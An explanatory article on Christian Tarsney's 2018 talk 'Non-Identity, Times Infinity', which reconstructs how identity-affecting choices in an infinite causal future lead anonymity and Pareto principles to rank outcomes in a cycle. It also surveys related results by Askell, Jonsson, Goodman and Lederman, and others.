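# "Non-Identity, Times Infinity": Christian Tarsney on choices that change who exists in an infinite world

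## The paper and the two problems it joins

"Non-Identity, Times Infinity" is a moral philosophy paper that Christian Tarsney presented twice in 2018. It is about how to compare outcomes (complete ways the world could go) without favouring any person, place or time. Tarsney argues that if infinitely many beings lie in our causal future, the part of the universe our actions can influence, then nearly every choice changes who infinitely many of them are. Plausible principles for comparing the outcomes then rank them in a circle.

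Tarsney, now an assistant professor, works mostly on ethics and decisions under uncertainty, according to the University of Toronto's *Christian Tarsney* page. He first presented "Non-Identity, Times Infinity" in July 2018 at a meeting of the International Society for Utilitarian Studies. The main conference days were 24 to 26 July, according to the programme, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *15th Conference of the International Society for Utilitarian Studies* (2018). OxTalks lists the second presentation as an hour-long talk at noon on 12 October 2018 at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research centre that Tarsney had joined the month before.

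The paper seems never to have gone beyond the Karlsruhe talk. The conference proceedings, *Utility, Progress, and Technology* (Schefczyk and Schmidt-Petri 2021), include a selection of the talks but not this one. Tarsney's CVs from October 2022 and August 2025 list the talk, but no paper of that title as published, under review or in preparation (Tarsney 2022, 2025). Tarsney did stay with the subject for a while, running an Oxford working group on infinite ethics in 2018 and speaking in Stockholm that December on how extreme uncertainty "might save infinite axiology". The closest published work is a chapter with Hayden Wilkinson, *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson 2023).

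The source for the argument is the one-paragraph abstract on the page for the Global Priorities Institute's *Global Priorities Seminar (Week 1, MT18)* (2018). Tarsney begins by saying that any normative theory that gives weight to the impartial value of an action's consequences needs an axiology, which is a theory of when one outcome, or one risky option, is better than another. Utilitarians hold such a normative theory, and so does someone who believes in rights and promises but thinks that, once those are respected, it is better to do more good than less. Tarsney does not single out person-affecting views, on which the moral weight of someone's welfare depends on whether that person exists now, will exist, or would exist whatever we choose.

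Tarsney then makes four claims:

- A natural way of extending finite axiologies to infinite worlds gives ideal results for agents who can make only a finite difference, and fails for agents who make an infinite one.
- A "very natural anonymity principle" seemingly has to be true if we can compare the outcomes at all when a choice changes infinitely many identities.
- Together with other very plausible assumptions, that principle produces cycles.
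- Several simple impossibility results follow, and they put a very high theoretical price on the belief that our actions matter impartially.

The abstract does not give a formula for the extension, the exact wording of the anonymity principle, a list of the other assumptions or a proof. Anyone who wants to test the argument has to reconstruct all of these from hints in the abstract and from related published work, and the result may differ from what Tarsney's audiences heard.

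### How choices change who exists

The "non-identity" of the title refers to a problem that Derek Parfit, James Woodward and Gregory Kavka made well known in the early 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. The problem starts from the fact that each conception joins one egg with one of many millions of sperm, so a small delay is enough for a different sperm to arrive first. The resulting child has different genes and, on the usual view of personal identity, is a different person, as a sibling would be. Parfit (1983) argued that rival energy policies pursued over several centuries lead to entirely different populations, because the timing of conception determines who comes into being.

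A national energy policy rearranges people's lives enough to change who comes to exist, and much smaller things do too. David Velleman writes in *Persons in Prospect* that people who go short in the twenty-second century because of our wastefulness will owe their existence to couplings that would never have occurred if we had turned down our thermostats and taken fewer showers. According to Jonsson's *Infinite Utility* (2021), the philosopher Hilary Greaves counts even helping someone across the street among the acts that change who comes to exist.

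A short delay on the street can change who is born. A driver who waits at the crossing gets home half a minute late, which delays the rest of the evening. If the driver and a partner conceive a child that night, it will very probably be a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. That child grows up, delays other people in conversation, takes a job someone else would have had, marries someone who would have married another person, and changes the timing of everyone nearby. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of people who would not otherwise have existed starts at one and doubles every five years. It would pass eight billion after 33 doublings, or 165 years.

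Parfit estimated that one or two centuries after a society chose a large social policy, it would contain no one who would have existed whichever policy it had chosen. Jonsson thinks it plausible that any two futures eventually have no one in common. Nobody can check this directly, since only one future happens. The claim rests on how sensitive conception is to timing, which few people dispute, and on the philosophical principle that a different egg and sperm make a different person, which is more open to challenge.

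Identity-affecting choices change which individuals come to exist. In Parfit's example Depletion, a society must either conserve a natural resource or use it up. If it uses the resource up, people live slightly better for a few centuries and then much worse for many centuries. Most of us think this is a bad choice, but it is hard to identify anyone it is bad for. The people alive at the start benefit. Those who live later would not have existed under conservation, and if their lives are worth living, they have no obvious complaint. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying what is wrong with such a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers conclude that some intuition must be rejected, and they most often reject the person-based intuition, roughly that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for someone.

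In a finite world, a simple alternative is to ignore identities and add up welfare. Jonsson gives Depletion numbers. One person lives in each period. Under conservation everyone has welfare 2, while under depletion the first two people have 3 and everyone afterwards has 1. If history stops after ten periods, the total is 20 under conservation and 14 under depletion. Conservation is therefore better by this measure, and the totals don't depend on whether the two histories contain the same people. This is one reason utilitarians have tended to regard non-identity as a problem for other theories.

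### Why infinite totals defeat simple addition

That remedy needs totals that we can compare. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite ethics*, explains how this comparison fails in an infinite world. According to modern cosmology, the world may contain infinitely many happy and unhappy people. In standard arithmetic, adding or subtracting a finite quantity leaves an infinite one unchanged, so if the world already contains infinite positive value, saving a life does not change the total. A theory that ranks outcomes by their totals then implies that saving the life and standing by are equally good. If there is infinite negative value as well, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and the theory cannot rank any outcomes.

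Adding up welfare also fails to register large improvements. Suppose two worlds have the same infinite population in the same arrangement, but everyone has welfare 1 in the first and 2 in the second. As Tarsney and Wilkinson observe, nearly everyone would call the second world better, yet both totals are infinite. The problem remains if we are unsure whether the world is infinite, because even a small chance of an infinite total makes the expected total of every option infinite or undefined. Tarsney and Wilkinson add that averaging views, egalitarian views and views that give priority to the worse off run into very similar difficulties, so replacing the sum with one of these does little to avoid the problem.

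A better repair is to compare the worlds location by location and add up the differences, instead of adding up each world and comparing the totals. This is probably what Tarsney means by a "natural way" of extending finite axiologies. Locations of value are whatever we assign welfare to, for instance persons. If you save a life, the two outcomes differ only for the person you saved and perhaps a few others. The differences at all the other locations are zero, however many there are, so the sum is finite and the rescue comes out better.

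### An infinite universe and an infinite causal future

The repair works as long as the outcomes differ at only finitely many locations, so it matters whether the infinity lies within the region we can affect. The universe may be spatially infinite and contain infinitely many inhabited planets, while we can influence only a finite region of it because no causal signal travels faster than light. Within that region, the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains, seems to end life as we know it at a finite date. Our choices may then replace every future person in the galaxies we can affect with someone else and still make only finitely many differences, while the rest of the universe cancels out. In that case we face the ordinary non-identity problem in an infinite universe, but the infinity does not interact with the problem.

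The two problems interact once the causal future contains infinitely many beings. Jonsson's endless version of Depletion shows how. Conservation now gives welfare levels of 2, 2, 2, 2 and so on, and depletion gives 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and so on. Both totals are infinite, so we look instead at the difference the choice makes to each person's welfare. No one lives in both futures, so suppose we count a person's absence as zero. Each person in the conservation future then contributes +2 in favour of conservation, and each person in the depletion future contributes −1, apart from two who contribute −3. If we take one person from each future in turn, every pair adds 2 − 1 = +1, except the two pairs with a −3 in them, which add −1 each, and the sum climbs without limit. If we take one person from the conservation future for every nine from the other, each group of ten (after the first few) adds 2 − 9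 = −7, and the sum falls without limit. The people and their welfare are the same in both tallies. Counting in order of birth would settle the matter, but it gives moral significance to a person's position in time, which Jonsson notes most writers on the subject have thought unjustified.

Tarsney's problem arises when two infinite outcomes have no people in common. The method that counted saving a life as an improvement then gives no answer, and the principle that seems necessary to get one leads to the cycle.

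The abstract concerns only the causal future. But Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that on evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it is evidence for, a spatially infinite universe might be enough to make your choice relevant to what happens at infinitely many locations. Such a universe would contain infinitely many near-copies of you, and your choice is evidence about theirs.

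### Could the causal future be infinite?

Tarsney writes in the abstract that our world seems increasingly likely to be infinite. For the universe as a whole, this claim has support because it follows from inflationary cosmology, which is influential but still disputed. Tarsney and Wilkinson think there is much weaker support for the claim that infinitely many locations of value lie in our causal future. They discuss three kinds of hypothesis that would make this second claim true, none of which is established physics.

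The most speculative possibility is infinite computation. Frank Tipler, and separately John Earman and John Norton, explored whether a machine could complete infinitely many steps in finite space and time. A later civilisation with such a machine might simulate infinitely many minds before the heat death of the universe. The prospects look poor. *Should We Believe in Infinity?*, a page on the website Reducing Suffering, concludes that infinite computation does not appear possible in a finite region of spacetime. It also treats Freeman Dyson's proposal for an intelligence that thinks for ever as unworkable, because the cosmological constant is positive and the temperature of empty space never falls to zero.

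Lee Smolin's "cosmological natural selection" is the hypothesis that universes produce other universes. Events in one universe would affect what happens in its offspring, so our influence could outlast the heat death of our own universe. Our descendants might even learn to create universes deliberately. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that we could then affect infinitely many beings in a fairly predictable way, since anything that helps humanity survive this century raises the chance that someone will later use the technology.

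The best-supported hypothesis draws on the leading cosmological model, in which the universe expands for ever and settles into a cold, nearly empty state. On some versions of the model, which Tarsney and Wilkinson take from the physicist Sean Carroll, that state still fluctuates at random. A fluctuation large enough to produce a working brain (a Boltzmann brain) or whole civilisations and galaxies (a Boltzmann universe) is extremely improbable in any given year, but with unlimited time both kinds occur infinitely often. Very slight changes in gravity or electric fields can alter when and how a fluctuation occurs, so what we do today may affect which of these beings come to exist.

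Tarsney and Wilkinson consider this the closest of the three, by a significant margin, to a plausible implication of established theory. But only some versions of the model have this consequence, and Carroll argues that it may itself be a reason to reject them. The usual worry is that if nearly all observers with experiences like ours were random fluctuations, we would have little reason to trust the observations that led us to the model.

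If the fluctuations do occur, nobody can foresee how a given act will affect them. Tarsney and Wilkinson say it is very hard to see how our evidence could make any particular Boltzmann brain more likely under one option than under another. This matters for decisions under uncertainty, but the abstract problem remains because it concerns the outcomes themselves, and two outcomes can contain entirely different people whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

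## Why comparisons run in a circle

### Adding up the differences

Almost every proposal for extending additive theories to infinite worlds implies a rule called Sum of Differences. In the version that Tarsney and Wilkinson give, V₁(l) is the value at location l in outcome O₁, and V₂(l) is the value at the same location in outcome O₂. A location that does not exist in an outcome counts as having value 0 there. O₁ is better than O₂ if

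Σ (V₁(l) − V₂(l)) > 0

where the sum covers every possible location. If the sum is exactly 0, the outcomes are equally good. The sum may be infinite, but it must not depend on the order in which we add the differences.

Suppose a choice affects three people in an infinite population, and everyone else has welfare 1 whatever happens:

| | l₁ | l₂ | l₃ | l₄ | l₅ | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
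| O₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | … |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so O₁ is better. We get the same answer if we look only at the three people affected, who have 2 units between them in O₁ and 1 in O₂.

The condition about order matters because some infinite sums change when we rearrange their terms. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, give the example 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/5 + .... Added in that order, the sum approaches about 0.307. If we instead take larger and larger batches of positive terms between the negative ones, the total grows without limit. Unlike points in time, people have no natural order that might settle which answer to use.

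Lauwers and Vallentyne set out an easier way to apply the rule to worlds with the same locations. Their method adds up the gains and losses separately, then compares the two totals if both are finite. If only one total is infinite, it outweighs the other. If both are infinite, the rule gives no verdict. The rule can therefore still give a verdict when there are infinitely many differences. For example, when everyone in an infinite population goes from welfare 1 to welfare 2, the gains are infinite and there are no losses, so the change is an improvement.

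Lauwers and Vallentyne also show that this way of ranking worlds follows from four assumptions:

- "At least as good as" is transitive: a world that is at least as good as a second one is also at least as good as anything the second one equals or beats.
- Worlds with finite totals rank by those totals.
- A world with at least as much value at every location is at least as good.
- Adding the same amounts to two worlds, location by location, does not change how they compare (they call this Zero Independence).

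To compare a world U with a world V, we can use Zero Independence to subtract V from both. That leaves a world of differences to compare with a world of zeros. If the differences have a finite total, U is better than V when the total is positive and worse when it is negative. If the gains are infinite and the losses finite, we can trim the gains to a finite amount that still exceeds the losses. The trimmed world is better than the world of zeros, and the untrimmed world is at least as good as the trimmed one, so U is better than V.

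Sum of Differences fits Tarsney's description of the "natural way" of extending finite theories. In the abstract for the Global Priorities Institute, he says this approach works very well when an agent makes a finite difference but breaks down in many cases where the difference is infinite.

### Where the rule gives no answer

The endless version of Depletion that Jonsson discusses is one of those cases. The gains from choosing conservation are 2 + 2 + 2 + …, and the losses are 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + …. Both sums are infinite, which is why the earlier tallies could go to plus or minus infinity.

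The rule would still not rank the two options even if conservation gave everyone a welfare of a million. When two worlds have no one in common, every good life in one counts in that world's favour, and every good life in the other counts against it. If both worlds contain infinite positive welfare, the gains and the losses are both infinite, whatever the individual levels are.

Jonsson explains why comparing welfare levels directly does not work as a general rule. The comparison makes conservation seem better than depletion, because nearly everyone has 2 under conservation and 1 under depletion. But suppose every generation contains a billion people with welfare 2 in one future and ten people with welfare 2.1 in another. The rule favours the second future, which a total utilitarian would find very doubtful. Counting people can't correct the rule, because over endless time both populations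 are infinite and the same size.

### Why anonymity seems necessary

A simpler pair of outcomes shows what comparing different populations would require. In outcome A, the people p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ and so on have welfare 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. In outcome B, a completely different population q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄ and so on has the same levels in the same order. Sum of Differences can't compare A and B, but surely they are equally good if they can be compared at all. Tarsney and Wilkinson discuss a risky version of this kind of case and find a verdict of equality especially tempting there, but they warn that natural ways of generalising it can lead to problems.

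The obvious generalisation is cross-population anonymity, the principle that two outcomes with no one in common are equally good if they have the same number of people at each welfare level. This is the most likely reading of the "very natural anonymity principle" in Tarsney's abstract.

According to the abstract, the principle seemingly must be true if we can compare such outcomes at all. One way to reconstruct the reasoning is to suppose that A is better than B and then swap the two populations, so that q₁ takes the place of p₁, p₁ takes the place of q₁, and so on. The swap turns A into B and B into A. If it makes no moral difference who is who, the ranking must survive the swap, so B is better than A, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning rules out B being better, so A and B are either equally good or incomparable.

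The argument works for any two outcomes that meet the conditions of cross-population anonymity, provided that only people's welfare matters, not when or where they live. We match each person with someone at the same welfare level in the other outcome and exchange the two. Anyone who rejects anonymity must then accept that the outcomes are incomparable. Amanda Askell, whose theorem Jonsson cites, accepts that most pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable.

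Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020) derive an anonymity principle in a different way in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*. They picture future people in the numbered rooms of an infinite hotel, where we can observe the welfare in each room but not who is staying there. They assume that moving the same people to different rooms makes no difference if everyone keeps the same welfare, and that replacing the guests makes no difference if the welfare in each room stays the same. They compare the second assumption to Parfit's "No Difference View". Together these imply that any rearrangement of welfare levels leaves an outcome equally good. This principle is stronger than cross-population anonymity because it also applies to worlds with the same people.

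Anonymity leads to some conclusions that are hard to accept. Asheim and colleagues repeat an example from Luc Van Liedekerke and Luc Lauwers in which every generation has 100 people. In one world, 99 people in each generation have welfare 1 and one has 0, while in the other, 99 have 0 and one has 1. Each world contains infinitely many people at each level, so anonymity makes them equally good, although the first looks far better. Asheim and colleagues agree that this is hard to defend if we can match people across the two worlds. They think the objection is weaker when the size of each generation also depends on the choice, because then there is no natural way to match people.

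The intuition against anonymity is strong, but it comes from counting generation by generation. This groups people by when they live, which the principle was meant to avoid.

### The cycle

To reconstruct Tarsney's cycle, we need only one more outcome, C, which is the same as A except that p₁ has welfare 2 instead of 1.

| Outcome | People | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, p₅, p₆… | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2… |
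| B | q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄, q₅, q₆… | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2… |
| C | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, p₅, p₆… | 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2… |

C is better than A by Pareto over persons, the principle that one outcome is better than another with the same people if it is better for some of them and worse for none. Here p₁ gains and nobody loses. C is also better by Sum of Differences, since the differences add up to 1.

A and B are equally good by cross-population anonymity, since they have no one in common and each has infinitely many people at level 1 and infinitely many at level 2. B and C are equally good for the same reason. Raising p₁ moved one person from one infinite group to another, which left both groups the same size. We can therefore match the people in C one to one with the people in B at the same level. At level 2, p₁ goes with q₂, p₂ with q₄, p₄ with q₆ and so on. At level 1, p₃ goes with q₁, p₅ with q₃ and so on.

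So C is better than A, A is exactly as good as B, and B is exactly as good as C. Pareto and anonymity alone produce this circle. If betterness and equal goodness are also transitive, C is better than itself, which is impossible.

If nearly every act changes who exists, people will rarely have to choose between A and C, which contain the same infinite population. The difficulty remains, because an axiology has to rank A and C whether or not anyone could choose between them.

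Someone who thinks time matters could accept that A and B are equally good but deny that B and C are. If the subscripts give the order of birth, the first person born has welfare 2 in C and 1 in B, and everyone born later has the same welfare in both. Jonsson's own solution compares whoever is born at a given time, so it avoids the circle by denying that B and C are equally good.

A similar circle arises from adding a person. Suppose everyone in an infinite population has welfare 1, and we add one more person at the same level. Sum of Differences makes the larger population better by 1. But by anonymity, a wholly different infinite population at welfare 1 is as good as both the original population and the enlarged one. This version depends on counting non-existence as 0, so anyone who denies that creating a happy person makes the world better can reject it. The circle through A, B and C does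 not depend on that assumption, because everyone in A also exists in C.

### The older conflict and its repair

Philosophers and economists already knew that anonymity and Pareto conflict when the same people exist in both outcomes. Tarsney and Wilkinson credit this result to Van Liedekerke (1995). It uses unrestricted anonymity, the principle that two worlds are equally good if they have the same locations and the same number of locations at each level of value. Asheim and colleagues illustrate the conflict with the levels 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Raising the second person from 0 to 1 makes the outcome better by Pareto, and lowering the first person from 1 to 0 instead makes it worse. But all three outcomes have infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so they are equally good by unrestricted anonymity.

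Most writers keep Pareto and limit anonymity. Finite Anonymity lets us exchange welfare levels among only finitely many people. This is consistent with Pareto, because when they exchange levels, one person can gain only if another loses. Somewhat stronger versions are also consistent with Pareto. For example, one version lets us divide the list of people into blocks of equal length and rearrange the levels within each block.

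Joel Hamkins and Barbara Montero instead gave up Pareto. In their example, a football team has infinitely many players with talents …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, and a trainer raises every talent by one. The list of talents is the same afterwards, so Hamkins and Montero conclude that the team is no better. Lauwers and Vallentyne reply by subtracting the old talent at each position from the new one, which leaves a team whose talents are all one. That team is better than a team whose talents are all zero, so by Zero Independence the trained team is better than the untrained one.

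That reply is persuasive, but it relies on comparing each position before and after the training. The limits on anonymity rely on a similar comparison. A finite rearrangement is one in which all but finitely many people keep the welfare they had. If the two outcomes have no one in common, nobody keeps anything, and Finite Anonymity never applies. Asheim and colleagues make the general point that every version of anonymity weaker than the unrestricted one presupposes a natural matching between the two outcomes, and that choices that change who exists leave no such matching. The usual repair protects Pareto within a population but gives no way to compare one population with another, which is probably why Tarsney describes the problem as harder than people had appreciated.

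The argument from exchanging populations also supports anonymity more strongly across populations than within one. Exchanging the people of A and B turns each outcome into the other, so neither can be better. By contrast, the rearrangement that turns the untrained team into the trained one turns the trained team into a still better one, and repeating it improves the team each time, without end. We can therefore hold that it doesn't matter who is who and still say that the training helped.

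### Pairing people up

Without anonymity, we might try to compare different populations by pairing each person in one with a person in the other. If the person from one world is better off in every pair, perhaps that world is better. This works for two finite populations of equal size. If such a pairing exists, that world has the higher total welfare, so no other pairing can reverse the result.

In infinite populations it can. Let n be any whole number, including zero and the negative ones. In one world, each person pₙ has welfare 2 + n/(1 + |n|), where |n| is n without its minus sign. In the other world, a different person qₙ has the same welfare as pₙ. Everyone's welfare lies between 1 and 3, and it rises with n:

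| n | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of pₙ | 1.33 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.67 |
| Welfare of qₙ₊₁ | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.75 |
| Welfare of qₙ₋₁ | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

If we pair each pₙ with qₙ₊₁, the q-person is better off in every pair. If we pair each pₙ with qₙ₋₁, the p-person is better off in every pair. Both pairings include everyone exactly once. So if a world counted as better whenever some pairing favoured it, each world would be better than the other.

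Hamkins and Montero's example of a team has the same structure, but the members' talents have no upper or lower limit, so a critic might blame the paradox on that. In Tarsney's example, nobody has an extreme level of welfare or a life not worth living. Asheim and colleagues construct a similar example with welfare levels between 0 and 1.

A stricter rule would call one world better only if it came out better under every pairing. This avoids the contradiction, but it can't rank the worlds here because different pairings give different results. It can't rank the worlds in endless Depletion either, because some pairings match a person from the conservation future with one of the two people who have welfare 3. We could instead choose one pairing, but we would need a reason to prefer it. Pairing pₙ with qₙ makes the worlds equally good, but the numbers are only labels, so they don't supply such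 a reason. Jonsson's point about the different-sized generations also applies. Being able to pair people up is weak evidence about which infinite world is better unless there is some moral reason to compare those particular people.

The same welfare levels also produce a cycle that is harder to escape. If each pₙ instead has the welfare that pₙ₊₁ had, everyone in the p-population is better off. The new world is therefore better than the old one, even on a weak version of Pareto that applies only when everyone gains. But the world of the q-people, like both of these worlds, has exactly one person at each level, so by cross-population anonymity it is as good as each of them. Here infinitely many people gain and nobody loses, so one can't object that the change is too small to improve an infinite world, as one might about helping p₁ in the original cycle.

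## What each way out costs

The cycle depends on cross-population anonymity and Pareto over persons, so rejecting either one prevents it. If we reject transitivity instead, the cycle remains but no longer implies that an outcome is better than itself.

### Calling the outcomes incomparable

Anyone who rejects anonymity but still thinks it doesn't matter who is who must call A and B incomparable. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, goes further and proves that such worlds are incomparable, using four axioms:

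- Pareto over persons.
- Transitivity of "at least as good as".
- The Permutation Principle: for any pair of worlds and any one-to-one reassignment of their people, there is a possible pair exactly like the first except for who is who.
- Qualitativeness: if one world is at least as good as another, the same holds in any pair exactly like them except for who is who.

The proof needs four worlds. Three can be A, B and C from the cycle. The fourth, D, is the same as B except that q₂ has welfare 1 instead of 2.

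| Outcome | People | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, p₅, p₆… | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2… |
| B | q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄, q₅, q₆… | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2… |
| C | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, p₅, p₆… | 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2… |
| D | q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄, q₅, q₆… | 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2… |

1. Suppose that A is at least as good as B.
2. Match the two populations as in the cycle: p₁ with q₂, p₂ with q₄, p₃ with q₁ and so on. Everyone has a partner at the same level except p₁, whose partner is better off.
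3. Let partners trade places in both worlds. A turns into D, because q₂ takes over p₁'s welfare of 1. B turns into C, because p₁ takes over q₂'s welfare of 2.
4. By Qualitativeness, D is at least as good as C.
5. By Pareto, B is better than D, and C is better than A.
6. So A is at least as good as B, which is better than D, which is at least as good as C, which is better than A. By transitivity A is better than itself, which is impossible.

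A is therefore not at least as good as B. The same argument with the populations reversed shows that B is not at least as good as A, so A and B are incomparable.

Goodman and Lederman (2024) give a shorter proof in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* that shows how close the theorem is to the cycle. Suppose A and B were equally good. C is better than A, so C would also be better than B. But B and C share no people and have the same number at each level, so exchanging their populations shows that neither can be better.

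Askell's result covers a very large class of worlds. For example, it implies that two worlds are incomparable if they have no one in common and each has infinitely many people at welfare 1, infinitely many at 5, and nobody outside that range. This holds however many people are at the levels in between, even if one world also has infinitely many people at 4 and the other has infinitely many at 3. Askell extends the result to many pairs of worlds that share some or all of their people.

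If nearly every act changes infinitely many identities, we often can't say that one act has a better outcome than another. Askell argues that this creates serious puzzles for non-consequentialist theories of permissible action as well as consequentialist ones.

We could avoid the theorem by rejecting Qualitativeness. But then the bare fact that a particular person, such as Obama, exists could make one world better than an otherwise identical one. Askell finds this highly objectionable and adds that it is unclear how such facts would help us rank infinite worlds.

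In *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality*, Nebel (2026) suggests that some partiality may be unavoidable. Nebel argues that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others. Nebel concludes that an ethics built up from the good of each individual makes value relative to the agent. Accepting this would mean giving up the impartial ranking that Tarsney's argument is about.

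### Whether a better rule could rank more

Goodman and Lederman show that, under certain conditions, no rule leaves fewer outcomes incomparable than Sum of Differences does. They keep Pareto and replace anonymity with Permutation Invariance, which is weaker than unrestricted anonymity. Under Permutation Invariance, the ranking of two worlds stays the same if we rearrange the people in both worlds in the same way.

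Quasi-Independence is a further condition. Suppose one world is at least as good as another, and we average each of them, person by person, with the same third world in the same proportions. The first average must then be at least as good as the second. Given these conditions and transitivity, Sum of Differences makes every comparison that any acceptable ranking can make, as long as each world has only finitely many different welfare levels.

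Sum of Differences can't rank the options in endless Depletion, so no ranking that meets the conditions can put conservation above depletion, at least if we count a person's absence as zero.

Quasi-Independence is the easiest condition to question, because it rules out some egalitarian views. Without it, Goodman and Lederman can construct a ranking that compares every finite group of people who gain with every equally large group of people who lose. This ranking puts infinitely many people at welfare 2 above infinitely many different people at 1, but it still can't rank endless Depletion, because of the two people at 3. It also ranks Jonsson's small, slightly happier generations above the much larger ones, the same result that was the objection to comparing levels directly.

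### Tarsney's later argument against incomparability

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, a paper since retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, argue against incomparability in general. They use two principles about lotteries:

- Negative Dominance: a lottery is not better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any possible outcome of the other.
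- Personal Good: if everyone has the same chance of existing in both lotteries, and one of them gives somebody better prospects and nobody worse ones, it is the better lottery.

Most of the paper concerns finite populations, but a footnote extends the argument to infinite ones. Let X be the pattern of welfare 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and let Y be 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. X⁺ is X with one person slightly better off. A coin toss decides which patterns two infinite groups, S and T, receive:

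| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | S gets X, T gets Y | S gets Y, T gets X |
| Lottery 2 | S gets X⁺, T gets X | S gets Y, T gets Y |

Suppose that replacing X with Y in either group always makes two outcomes incomparable, and that a slight improvement for one person doesn't change this. We then can't compare any outcome of the second lottery with any outcome of the first, so by Negative Dominance the second lottery isn't better. Yet by Personal Good it is better, because it improves one person's prospects and leaves everyone else's as they were.

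Anyone who accepts both principles must therefore deny that X and Y are incomparable in this way. But Tarsney and colleagues also show that the two principles conflict in infinite cases even when nothing is incomparable. In their example there are infinitely many possible states, with probabilities 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on. The first state contains one person, the second adds two more, the third adds another four, and so on. In each state the newcomers have welfare −1 and everyone else has +1. The newcomers outnumber the rest by one, so total welfare is certain to be −1. Yet each person, if they exist, has a two-thirds chance of having welfare +1.

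A second lottery reverses all the signs, so total welfare is certain to be +1, but each person's chance of being at +1 falls to one third. By Personal Good, the first lottery is better. But on a total utilitarian view, every outcome of the first lottery is worse than every outcome of the second, so by Negative Dominance the first can't be better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that the two principles can't both hold universally, and they leave open which one fails. Their argument bears on Askell's result, but its premises are least secure in infinite cases.

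### Comparing places and times

Someone who wants to compare more outcomes can treat positions in space and time, rather than persons, as the locations of value. Hayden Wilkinson, Tarsney's co-author on longtermism, does this in *Infinite Aggregation* (2021). The positions stay the same even when a choice replaces the whole population. They also have a natural order, which people lack.

An example Jonsson discusses shows the advantage of adding up welfare in order of time. One person lives in each period. In one world welfare repeats the pattern 2, 2, 1, and in another, with different people, it repeats 1, 1, 2. Each world has infinitely many people at each level, so the worlds are incomparable on Askell's axioms. If we add up welfare in order of time, the first world gains 1 unit on the second every three periods and comes out better.

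The cost is a conflict with Pareto over persons, which James Cain pointed out in 1995. In Jonsson's version, called Ordeal, each person lives for two periods, with a bad one followed by a better one:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | … | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | −2 | 4 | | | | 2 |
| p₂ | | −8 | 16 | | | 8 |
| p₃ | | | −32 | 64 | | 32 |
| p₄ | | | | −128 | … | 128 |
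| Total | −2 | −4 | −16 | −64 | … | |

In Ordeal, every life is good overall, but total welfare in every period is negative. Compared with a world where the same people have welfare 0 throughout, Ordeal is better for everyone but worse at every time.

Welfare grows without limit in Ordeal, but the conflict does not depend on that. Suppose one person is born in the first year and the number of births quadruples each year. Everyone has welfare −1 in their first year of life and +1 in each of the next two. The yearly totals are then −1, −3, −11, −44 and so on, even though each life is worth +1 overall.

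Jonsson considers the problem a decisive reason not to take times as the locations, and says that Wilkinson acknowledges the problem. It is hard to see whom we would benefit by preferring the world of zeros. Askell also thinks we should keep Pareto over persons and reject views that add up welfare across regions of space and time.

### Comparing people born at the same time

Jonsson tries to keep whole lives as the units of value without giving up the order of time. Jonsson's locations are "people at times", meaning whoever is born at a given time, just as "the next president" means whoever wins the election. The person born in the year 3000 would be one individual if we conserve resources and another if we deplete them, but Jonsson compares the two as if they were the same person.

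Jonsson derives this from Parfit's No Difference View, according to which it makes no moral difference whether a choice affects the same people or different people. We can therefore reason as though our choice didn't affect identities, in which case the same person would be born at a given time in both futures.

The options in Endless Depletion can now be ranked. From the third period onwards, whoever is born has welfare 2 under conservation and 1 under depletion. Jonsson applies a principle from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, which says that one world is better than another if all but finitely many locations are above some level in the first and below some lower level in the second. The only exceptions here are the two people with welfare 3, so conservation is better. Ordeal is no longer a problem either, because each location contains a whole life, and every life in Ordeal is good.

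This view still conflicts with Pareto over persons in a case Jonsson takes from Askell. A freezer holds infinitely many fertilised eggs, e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. An island has room for one person at a time, and its living conditions alternate between poor (welfare 1) and good (welfare 2). We assume an egg becomes the same person no matter when we incubate it.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
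|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| First order | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ | e₅ | e₆ | e₇ | e₈ |
| Second order | e₃ | e₁ | e₅ | e₂ | e₇ | e₄ | e₉ | e₆ |

The person from e₁ has welfare 1 in the first order and 2 in the second, and everyone else has the same welfare in both, so the second order is better by Pareto over persons. These are the welfare levels of A and C in the cycle. On Jonsson's view the two orders are equally good, because whoever is born in a given period has the same welfare either way.

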